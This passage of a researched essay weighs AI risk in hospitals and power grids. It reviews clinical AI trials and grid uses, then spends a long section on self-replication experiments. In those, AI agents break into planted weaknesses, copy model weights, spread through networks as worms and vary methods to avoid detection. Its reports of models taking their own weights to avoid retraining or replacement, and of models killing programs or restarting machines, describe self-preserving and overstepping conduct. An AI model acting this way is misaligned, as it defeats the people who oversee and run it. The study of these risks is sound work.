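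Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), however, in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, include the management of utility grids among activities that are neither complex nor tightly coupled by Perrow's definitions. They cite earlier researchers' findings that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about their work. Complexity in Perrow's sense requires interactions that nobody can fully predict. This argument is stronger on complexity than on coupling, because knowing the system well does not slow a fall in grid frequency. It also becomes weaker if operators hand decisions to models that learn their behaviour from data and that the operators cannot fully predict.

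Hospitals are harder to classify because only some parts of them seem to be both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow puts hospitals as a whole in that category. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, does the same, but describes many other health care organisations as complex and not tightly coupled. Within a hospital, surgeons cannot stop halfway through an operation, and *Reimagining the Intensive Care Unit as a Complex Adaptive System* describes how delays in diagnosis or discharge can spread through an intensive care unit. On an ordinary ward, however, staff can often repeat a test, ask a colleague or wait an hour.

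Hospitals also have no physical connection that could spread a missed diagnosis the way a power grid spreads the overload from a failed line, so most faults in hospital AI would repeat without cascading. In Perrow's terms, a flawed score at 500 hospitals is the same component failure repeated 500 times, and he considers component failures preventable and much more common than system accidents. The exception is a fault that disables a shared system everywhere at once, because hospitals then cannot turn to their neighbours for help as they normally would.

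Perrow's theory gives no estimate of how often disasters should happen. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* gives nuclear weapons as an example of a complex, tightly coupled system with very few accidents. Perrow stresses that catastrophes also need bad luck. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because other conditions, such as the wrong wind direction or a crowded neighbourhood, were missing.

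Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers only one engineering remedy, adding backups (redundancy), which makes a system more complex. Engineers can also simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. For AI, a second copy of the same model is a poor backup because it has the same faults. A fixed limit on how much power the software may switch at once would protect a grid better, because it works whatever the fault is.

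### Correcting every copy at once

Defenders of shared systems could reply that a supplier can correct every copy at once. If 500 hospitals had each built their own risk score, people would have to find and fix the faults in 500 products.

A shared product can also make rare faults easier to find. Suppose a fault harms one patient in 10,000 and each hospital treats 20,000 patients a year. Each hospital sees about two cases a year, which its staff may well put down to chance. But 500 hospitals together see about 1,000 cases a year, or about 19 a week, so a supplier that collected all their reports could spot the pattern within weeks.

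This is a good reply when harm builds up slowly, somebody is looking for it and the supplier controls the copies. The total harm is roughly the number of sites, times the harm per site per week, times the number of weeks until the fix. If a fault delays one diagnosis a week at each of 500 hospitals, a supplier that fixes it in two weeks limits the total to 1,000 delayed diagnoses. If nobody notices for six months, the total reaches 13,000.

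The faults that monoculture researchers describe are easy to overlook. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that the harm can continue at a low level, with no sudden failure to draw attention to it. A hospital may also have no way of knowing that a patient it sent home became seriously ill elsewhere, and so cannot report the case.

Even when the supplier knows about a fault, it may not be able to correct every copy. It cannot recall open-weight models, and a hospital that has adapted a model to its own patients may have to redo that work after each correction. Warnings can also fail to reach the people who need them. ECRI ranks failures to communicate recalls of home diabetes technology fourth on its list of hazards for 2026.

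On a power grid, there is often no time to fix faulty software before it causes harm. If it disconnects thousands of batteries at once, customers can lose power within seconds. Automatic protection and spare capacity have to deal with the immediate failure, because a software update can only prevent later ones.

Updating every copy at once can also cause the failure, as CrowdStrike's faulty security update did in July 2024. Suppliers can reduce this risk by sending each update to a few sites first and waiting to see what happens, but the other sites then keep the old fault for longer.

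## The view that physical limits, defenders and benefits keep the risk manageable

Some security specialists and technology scholars think that familiar defences can contain both rogue agents and faulty software. Some developers, clinicians and energy analysts argue that AI already prevents harm and that delaying it also harms people. People can hold one view without the other. Someone who doubts that AI can spread by itself may also doubt that it helps patients, and a hospital may want AI to check its diagnoses but be very worried about AI worms.

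### How hard it is to hide a large model

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist who was not involved in Palisade's experiments, accepts that they were probably the first in which an AI model broke into a server and copied itself there. He doubts that the attack would work as well against a real company. Palisade had planted the weaknesses itself, and O'Reilly told The Guardian that such test environments are often "like soft jelly", according to Futurism. His main objection is that sending a 100-gigabyte file through a company's network after every break-in would be so conspicuous that even moderate monitoring should detect it.

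In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, also points to hardware limits. He thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos cannot currently replicate itself because it needs too much computing power. He is more worried about criminals using agents to speed up attacks they already know how to carry out.

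For O'Reilly to be right, defenders only have to remove the average copy before it produces a successor. With 45-minute rounds, they have about 56 minutes to do so at a success rate of 81% and about two and a quarter hours at 33%. If the agent finds a suitable server in only one round out of ten, the 56 minutes become more than nine hours. An alarm that cuts off the transfer works better, because the copy never starts.

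File size is a weaker objection for small models. Qwen3.6-27B would take up about 27 gigabytes rather than 119, and Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* reports that the model's run across four countries took 2 hours and 41 minutes. O'Reilly is also describing companies that monitor their networks. Home users rarely do, and a business that runs AI on its own servers may be used to large downloads.

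The sceptics' argument is stronger if one considers size and ability together. Small models are easier to move and hide but less capable, while the most capable ones need expensive machines that are watched more closely. This trade-off becomes less reassuring as small models improve. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, calls Palisade's agent "a worm with a planner attached", but he thinks the speed of improvement is new. In a year, the success rate of Anthropic's best models at this task rose from 6% to 81%. Watkins, too, calls the research a warning about where attacks are heading.

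### Slow adoption in dangerous work

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that a better model changes little by itself, because someone has to build products with it and organisations have to rearrange their work around those products. Electricity did little to raise factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once owners redesigned whole factories around production lines.

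Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, and found that most relied on statistical methods that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because nobody can test a complex model under every condition it will be used in. Their example is a sepsis score from Epic, a maker of hospital records software. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the model was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for it.

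The example also counts against them, because hospitals were already using the score when its weakness became known. Their prediction fits grid control rooms better than American hospitals, nearly a third of which had generative AI by 2024.

They reply that the number of users exaggerates how much AI is used. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. That is a good reason to expect slow economic change, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a risk score that runs automatically on every inpatient takes up almost no working hours and can still be wrong about every patient.

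### Making hospitals and grids harder to hurt

Besides expecting slow adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against misuse should be at the places where AI could do harm, because a model often has too little information to identify what its work is for. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, but an email filter can still catch the fraudulent message. The same protections would help against a human criminal, a criminal with an AI agent, or an agent acting on its own.

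Defenders can also use AI to search their own systems for weaknesses before an attacker does, and they usually have better access to those systems. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands, a policy they call nonproliferation. They think it would be nearly impossible to enforce and would create a monoculture.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Their proposals include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of AI failures and help for defenders in adopting AI. Many people who fear replication could agree to all of these. The dispute is over open-weight models, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour because they make the means of defence more widely available. They admit that open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend them only cautiously.

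Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, narrows the claim further. It argues that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. Kapoor and Narayanan name hospitals and power grids among the under-defended systems that "will be at real risk", and they call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. They still prefer building resilience to restricting models, because they think open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best commercial ones.

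*AI as Normal Technology* cites the early internet as a reason for optimism. Teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines, and defenders caught up through better software, faster security fixes and rewards for people who reported flaws. But failures in hospitals or power grids may kill people before defenders catch up, whereas a shop that goes offline for a day loses sales. The paper's view is best read as a forecast that depends on spending that has mostly not happened yet. Narayanan is more optimistic in slides with the same title: "We have work to do but we're on track."

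### Breast screening in Sweden

The argument for faster adoption needs evidence that AI helps people, and some of the best comes from breast screening. In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the AI software Transpara highlighted suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a single radiologist read about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group.

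*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that one radiologist using AI, joined by a second for the riskiest tenth of cases, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for two radiologists without AI. False alarms did not increase significantly, and radiologists had 44.2% less reading to do.

The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial's designers had decided to accept AI as no worse if its rate was at most 20% higher. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI met that standard. The interval also includes 1, so there may be no difference. The ASCO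 Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* therefore overstates the result on interval cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose significantly with AI, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of the rise comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers afterwards, so it is not quite a separate benefit from the higher detection rate. Dividing the cancers found at screening by those plus the interval cancers gives almost the same percentages: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) with AI, and 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) without.

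In groups of about 53,000 women each, AI led to about 74 more cancers being found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. On those figures, most of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found more than two years later or not at all. Finding them early may still save lives. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. The trial has not measured long-term outcomes.

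Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, lists other limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The researchers tested one AI system with one type of machine in one country, and the radiologists had moderate to high experience. But in a German study of 463,094 women, which was not randomised, detection was also higher with AI, at 6.7 per 1,000 compared with 5.7 without.

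### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Its assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem and yellow for advice the officer may ignore. A red warning stays on screen until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer still makes every decision.

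*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. About half of the clinicians had an AI tool to support their decisions. Independent physicians judged that this group made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the clinicians without it. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18, and one fewer with a treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that without AI, about a third of visits involved a diagnostic error and more than half involved a treatment error.

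But the physicians judged care from the written notes, and a tool that improves notes can make care look better than it was. When Penda staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

A randomised trial in 2026 had the same result. Researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, at 16 clinics with more than 9,600 patients. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, describes the tool as safe and says it improved decisions without significantly changing short-term outcomes. ReachMD reports treatment failure rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without.

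The trial could have missed a modest benefit or a modest harm. By a rough calculation, the difference is uncertain by more than half a percentage point either way, which is over a quarter of the failure rate. Two weeks of follow-up would also miss some of the most important outcomes. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult led her to refer a child with a heart defect whom she would otherwise have sent home. Such a case might not count as a treatment failure within 14 days, whether or not she caught it.

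### Better forecasts and faster studies for grids

For electricity, the case rests more on the size of the problems than on measured results. CSIS puts the cost of congestion on American transmission lines at over 20 billion dollars a year. When a line reaches its limit, operators have to leave cheap power unused on one side and buy expensive power on the other. They have traditionally set these limits low enough to be safe in hot, still weather. AI that predicts conditions along the line can show when wind or cold air would let the line carry more, though better limits would save only some of the 20 billion dollars.

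More accurate forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine would let operators keep fewer power stations on standby and send repair crews out before a storm arrives. CSIS cites a review that found dozens of documented improvements from AI in energy systems, but says the electricity sector's tools are still at the pilot stage. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding more tools, including some that support operators in real time.

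Promoters also hope to shorten the wait for new power stations, typically about five years from connection request to commercial operation. According to MeriTalk (2026), Duane Verner of Argonne National Laboratory told a conference that a model from Argonne and other national laboratories had done grid computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. This is a developer's claim about demonstration projects. Even if the same speedup were possible everywhere, it would shorten only the computing. If computing takes up a tenth of a five-year wait, the speedup saves just under six months and leaves four and a half years of negotiation, paperwork and construction.

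### What refusing AI would cost

If MASAI's results held elsewhere, a programme that screened a million women without AI would miss about 1,400 cancers that it could have found with AI. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult could prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest, argues that the main obstacle is now the gap between what models can do and how clinics use them. People who want to restrict AI in hospitals have to account for the patients who might lose these benefits.

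However, AI should be compared with the best alternative, not with doing nothing. Before it used language models, Penda added simple decision trees, which used no AI, to its records system. Within a year, with the help of other quality programmes, staff went from following national guidelines 40% of the time to over 90%. The trees covered only some common conditions, so Penda wanted more, but a clinic with neither system might gain a lot from the decision trees.

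Supporters of faster adoption also tend to speak of AI's benefits as a whole, when most of them don't require giving AI any power to act:

| Benefit | What the AI does | Who can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| More cancers found | Highlights areas on a mammogram | The radiologist |
| Less reading for radiologists | Decides which mammograms get a second reader | One radiologist instead of two |
| Fewer errors in clinics | Comments on the clinician's notes | The clinician |
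| Better forecasts, faster connection studies | Gives figures to planners and operators | Staff, with hours or months to check |
| More power over existing lines | Recommends a limit or sets it | The operator, if the AI only recommends |
| Many small batteries working as one power station | Controls them directly | Automatic limits on the equipment |

Advice helps only if people act on it. Clinicians had to click a button to use Penda's first language-model assistant. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. The later version worked better partly because it was harder to ignore, but this is also true when its advice is wrong.

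In MASAI, Transpara saved time by deciding which women's scans would be read by one radiologist instead of two. This gave it a small amount of authority, though it didn't diagnose anyone. In Norwegian screening data, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have looked at the remaining 12.9%. A newer version gave 93.5% the top score. That update was an improvement, but a worse one would leave more women with cancer without a second reader at every clinic that installed it.

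Refusing to let AI act sacrifices the most benefit where no person could do the job, such as managing the thousands or millions of small devices in a virtual power plant. The loss is smallest, for now, in the autonomous control of protection settings and power flows. That technology is still in research, so a utility gives up very little by waiting for better evidence.

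## Whether AI systems can copy themselves onto other machines

People who fear rogue copies and people who expect defenders to contain them disagree partly about what AI systems can already do. Several research groups have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves, with success rates from 0% to 90%. Much of that range comes from how much of the work the researchers did for the model. To spread without help, an agent has to get a model's weights, find a machine that can run them, gain control of it, copy the files, start the copy and keep it running. Each of the main tests since 2024 left out at least one of these steps or made it easy.

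### Copying without a break-in

In the easiest test, researchers give an AI agent access to everything it needs and tell it to copy itself. A team at Fudan University tried this in late 2024 with two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They gave each model tools for working with a computer's operating system and told it to replicate. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, Llama produced a separate, working copy in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten.

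Most of the work was routine system administration, such as copying and running files, writing short scripts and checking for errors. The models still had to complete a long series of steps and deal with missing files and conflicting software. They sometimes did so by shutting down other programs or restarting the machine, which the researchers had not expected. On a server that a hospital ward relied on, a restart could do harm even if the new copy never did anything.

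In one version of the test, the model was told to watch for signs that someone was about to shut it down and to copy itself before that happened. In another, it had to tell its copy to make a further copy, and so on. The models could follow these instructions, but that is not evidence that they would try to escape without being told to.

Ten trials are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since five successes are compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 76%. Pan and colleagues, also at Fudan, reported a larger study in March 2025, in which 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, copied itself in 70% of attempts, according to Air and colleagues. At one byte per weight, a model that size takes up about 32 gigabytes, which fits easily on one data-centre chip. So by early 2025, an agent with access to a suitable machine could copy itself without a leading commercial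 model or a large cluster.

### Renting computers, taking weights and staying online

Outside a laboratory, an agent would rarely find a suitable machine ready to use. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published RepliBench, a set of tests for the other abilities an agent would need. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided these into four areas: obtaining resources such as money, taking a model's weights off the machines that hold them, installing the model on new computers, and staying there for a long time. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families. They concluded that none was a credible threat, although the models completed many of the component tasks and were improving quickly.

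Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. This measure is lenient because it counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts works. A model that succeeds in 6.7% of attempts has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Counting this way makes sense for a single task, since an agent or a criminal can often try again, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can complete a whole sequence of tasks. If four steps each work 6.7% of the time and any failure ends the attempt, about one attempt in 50,000 succeeds.

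The models struggled particularly with identity checks, which companies that rent out computing power may require of new customers. These checks make it harder for an agent to rent machines, but they do not stop an agent that breaks into machines or uses an account a person has opened for it.

Air and colleagues report that success on AISI's measure of self-replication ability rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. But in RepliBench, models attempted the tasks separately, so no agent had to carry on from its own earlier mistakes. AISI says the effects of successful replication could range from a minor annoyance, such as an unusually nasty spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. It recommends catching the ability early because the consequences may be hard to reverse.

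Researchers have tested whether copies stay online less thoroughly than other parts of self-replication. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard test with separate scales for replication and persistence. Its definition requires that a model be able to keep replicating and to do so in different computing environments. A copy that answers one question and then crashes would not meet this definition, though most experimenters would record it as a success.

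### Breaking in first

Before 2026, researchers had mostly studied breaking into computers and copying models separately. Palisade combined the two in the experiments it published in May.

The researchers gave the agent a single instruction to gain control of a named target machine and install a working copy of the model there. The target ran a web application with one planted weakness and had hardware capable of running the model. The agent had to find and exploit the weakness, move the files, install the software and start the copy, all without human help. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. In the main experiments, the two machines were separate compartments on one physical server, so the files did not have to cross the internet.

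Palisade ran more than 1,000 experiments in all. For five of the models, here is how far the agents got in the runs where they did not refuse the task:

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
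| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

Opus 4 took control of the target every time but almost never managed to copy the large model over and start it. The rise from 6% to 81% therefore comes entirely from those later steps. Because Opus 4 already succeeded at every hack, Palisade would need harder targets to test whether Anthropic's newer models are better at hacking.

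The improvement is still too large to be due to chance. With 36 runs each, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 2 to 18% for Opus 4 and 65 to 90% for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's models also improved. GPT-5 succeeded in none of 47 runs and GPT-5.1 in none of 85, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36. All these closed models were trying to install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rather than their own weights, and Palisade did not test whether they could get their own weights off a developer's servers.

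The open-weight models copied their weights. Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single chip, failed at the break-in in 20 of its 48 runs, more than at any later step. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B broke in slightly more often but failed in more runs afterwards. With so few runs, the smaller model's higher success rate may be due to chance. Air and colleagues say the failures late in a run typically happened because file transfers timed out or the agent ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Better supporting software could probably fix both problems, and the researchers had not tuned theirs for this task.

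Two other models in the experiment show how fast small models have improved. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took control of the target in 9 of 25 runs and never produced a working copy. Its successor, which has the same number of weights, took control in 25 of 31 runs and produced four working copies.

For an outbreak to grow, the copies must also copy themselves. To test this, the researchers saved a machine running a new copy, had that copy attack a second target, and then repeated the process with a third. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%) at the second stage and 6 of 94 (6%) at the third. The copies had the same weights as the original and the later targets had different weaknesses, so the decline from 19% doesn't mean that the copies were worse.

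In the most striking result, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself along a chain of machines in four countries. After a single instruction on the first machine, it set up working copies on the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment, with the last copy still able to continue. They had made the next target appear under the same name each time, so no copy had to search for one. If each step works 33% of the time, three in a row will work in just under 4% of attempts. One completed chain proves that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it would happen.

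The main reason to be careful with all these numbers is that the weaknesses were planted. Air and colleagues concede that their targets lacked the protections a real company would add, such as firewalls and intrusion detection, and that login details were easier to find than usual. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who doubts the attack would work against a monitored company, also thinks the idea is less new than it seems. "Malware has been moving copies of itself around for decades," he said, according to Futurism, though as far as he knows, no malware has copied itself along with a language model outside a laboratory.

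However, AI agents can find weaknesses that nobody planted. Air and colleagues cite an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos discovered and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped the closed environment it was running in. It did not copy its weights anywhere. Other AI systems have copied themselves onto prepared machines, but neither experiment combined a real break-out with self-copying.

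Palisade's agents also moved the files by several methods and set up each copy slightly differently, so a defender could not rely on one fixed pattern to detect them. In a minority of successful runs, they downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of taking them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested it. This weakens O'Reilly's point about sending a huge file from one company machine to another, because a download from a well-known website may look like ordinary work at a firm that uses AI. As a simple precaution, defenders can block such websites on machines that have no reason to use them.

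### Spreading through an unfamiliar network

Palisade told its agents which machine to attack, whereas Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, left the agent to work out for itself how to move through a network. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, a mixture of Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They gave the machines weaknesses common in company networks. The agent then had seven days to spread without human involvement.

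The researchers repeated this 15 times. On average, the agent found 31.3 weaknesses, took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Its copies made further copies for about five generations on average and seven at most.

All this took only an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics chip. Earlier evaluators had dismissed models of this size as too weak to be much of a threat. Guan and colleagues think those evaluators mistook a lack of knowledge for a lack of judgement. In their view, a small model can decide sensibly what to do next but may not know the technical details, which other software can supply.

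They therefore built a lot of custom software around the model. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 467*, this software splits each decision into separate calls to the model for drafting a plan, comparing it with what the agent has already tried, choosing a tool and judging whether the agent is making progress. The agent also had ready-made tools for finding machines, breaking into them and copying itself.

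A criminal could write these tools once and use them against every target, so the results are a fair guide to what a skilled criminal group might build. They are a much weaker guide to what a rogue AI agent could do, because the agent would have to write or find such tools itself, and the Toronto team did not test whether it could.

When the agent took over a machine with a suitable graphics chip, it installed the model there. On weaker machines it installed only the surrounding software, which sent queries to a machine that had the model. This lets a worm reach devices far too small to run a language model. But copies without a model stop working if defenders cut them off from every machine that has one, so defenders would do well to look for those machines first.

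The experiment also gives some idea of how far retrying can make up for unreliability. The success rates that Clark reports for finding a weakness, exploiting it and copying the agent multiply to about 37%. These seem to be rates for single attempts, and the worm reached more than 37% of the network because different copies could retry a machine after an earlier attempt had failed. If every retry had an independent 37% chance, three tries per machine would have captured about 75% of the network. The worm reached only 62%, even though it had a week and, by the end, about 20 copies, so some machines were probably beyond this agent however often it tried.

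In the same environment, the agent read published warnings about three weaknesses that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended, and used them to exploit those weaknesses. Guan and colleagues compare this with WannaCry, the 2017 worm that disrupted Britain's National Health Service. A fix for the weakness WannaCry used had been available for months, but many organisations hadn't installed it. A worm that could act on a new warning within days would give them much less time to install a fix.

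They also argue that an AI worm would make it cheaper to adapt attacks to each target, because the victims would pay for the computing. Ordinary worms already spread at almost no cost per machine, but only to machines with the weaknesses their makers prepared for. Expert hackers can adapt to each target but are expensive, so attackers have saved them for valuable ones. The argument is a reasonable inference from the experiment, although the saving would be smaller if defenders removed copies quickly and the attacker had to keep starting again.

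The experiment can't show how quickly that would happen. The researchers gave the worm no means of hiding because they did not want to build something criminals could use. A stealthier worm might last longer, and a well-monitored network might stop either one. The researchers have also, sensibly, withheld the code and parts of the method from the public, so few outsiders can check the results. The paper was still under peer review when they released it.

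### Copying to household devices

The Toronto worm still needed some machines with powerful chips. In tests at Anthropic, published on October 12, 2026, Zhou and Freeman studied whether a replicator could work without such machines. They tested parts of the problem separately.

Zhou and Freeman found that a model with nine billion weights could get a language model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. These ranged from a small Nvidia board to Apple computers and Google's own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. To get enough computing power from cheap devices, they also linked 15 television boxes to run one larger model. At the speed they achieved, a 100,000-token job would take about three days.

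The researchers tested whether the agent could spread across eight simulated Android devices. They had left the devices open, so the agent only had to move from one to the next, transfer the files and start a model. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

GLM-5.2 was installing a smaller model rather than copying itself, and no other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. Small models could ask a larger one for help, but they could not make good use of it. For now, the models that can do the whole job are too large for household devices, and those that fit make too many mistakes.

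Zhou and Freeman expect small models, those with 30 billion weights or fewer, to match GLM-5.2 on the simplified tests by the end of 2026 if past progress continues. GLM-5.2 has about 25 times that many weights.

Small models can already complete many of the individual steps needed to copy themselves onto another machine, and fail mainly when they have to string the steps together. Suppose the job has eight steps and a model gets each one right 75% of the time. It will complete the whole job in about 10% of attempts. If it improves to 95% per step, it will complete the job in about 66% of attempts. A model can therefore go from usually failing to usually succeeding without improving very much at any one step.

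The same arithmetic makes the forecast less reliable for real devices, which would add steps that the researchers removed, such as getting past security. One extra step that works half the time would cut the chance of success from 66% to 33%. Matching GLM-5.2 on the simplified tests would therefore be a worrying sign, but it would not show that a system can copy itself onto real devices.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone well beyond what these tests support. A month earlier, he suggested that within a year AI might hijack "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet. The Korea Times notes that Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, also considers the threat less novel than it seems. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about open models because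 it sells access to closed ones, so outside groups have good reason to repeat the tests.

### Ability and inclination

In all these experiments, people told the agent to spread or gave it a task that required copying. A criminal who released an AI worm would do the same, so that threat depends on whether agents can copy themselves. A rogue agent would also have to try to copy itself without being told to, and there is much less evidence on whether agents would do this.

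Models sometimes refuse instructions to copy themselves. In Palisade's experiments, GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4 of 40. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate falls from 33% to 15% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 81% to 72%. Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their main figures, which is reasonable for a study of ability, since an attacker can ask again or choose another model.

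The refusals were also inconsistent. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62% of runs at the first stage of the chain, in none at the second and in 78% at the third, though the tasks were similar. Even consistent refusals would be weak protection for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing.

Whether models copy themselves without being told to seems to depend heavily on the situation. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory gave AI agents access to a cluster (a group of machines with software that starts and stops programs on them) and put the agents under operational pressure. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models tried to copy themselves.

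That is a high share, but companies use such clusters to start more copies of a program when there is more work. An agent that does this may be overdoing a normal part of the job, and the copies remain on machines that the owner controls and can switch off. Too many copies could still take computing power from other programs, which might matter a lot if a hospital ran its records system on the same cluster.

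Other researchers have set up situations in which a model had something to gain by escaping. In one set of experiments that Air and colleagues cite, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Current models can evidently behave this way, but the researchers had to arrange unusual circumstances to see it often.

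AISI, by contrast, has so far reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although models' measured ability to replicate rose from about 5% to about 60%.

Air and colleagues worry that this will change as developers train agents to pursue longer goals with less supervision. An agent with a long task does better if it keeps running, controls more resources and avoids shutdown, so training that rewards finishing long tasks may also reward those behaviors. This is a prediction from theory, and it would be stronger if someone showed that models trained on longer tasks make more unprompted attempts than otherwise similar models.

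AISI's finding suggests that today's models rarely, if ever, try to replicate, but no set of tests can rule out rare attempts. If a model made none in 1,000 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a million copies each doing one such task would make up to about 3,000 attempts. Most would probably fail at one of the steps that researchers have so far made easy in tests.

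## Whether copies of one system fail or act together

If a million copies of a model made 3,000 attempts to replicate, the attempts might happen one at a time over a year or all in the same week. Ordinary faults can also cluster, and hospitals and grids cope much worse when they do. The chance of clustering depends on how much the systems have in common and, for agents that can exchange messages, on whether they work together.

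### A small shared fraction changes the odds

Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance per year of a serious fault in an AI system, so that on average one hospital has a fault each year. If the faults are independent, at least one hospital has a fault in 63% of years, but ten or more have one in the same year only about once in 13 million years. If all 100 depend on one system that fails everywhere or nowhere, every hospital has the fault in one year out of 100 on average, and none has it in the other 99.

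Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers describe them with the beta factor, which, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), is still the default method in standards such as IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The method divides each component's failures into independent ones and common-cause ones, which hit the whole group:

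β = common-cause failures ÷ all failures

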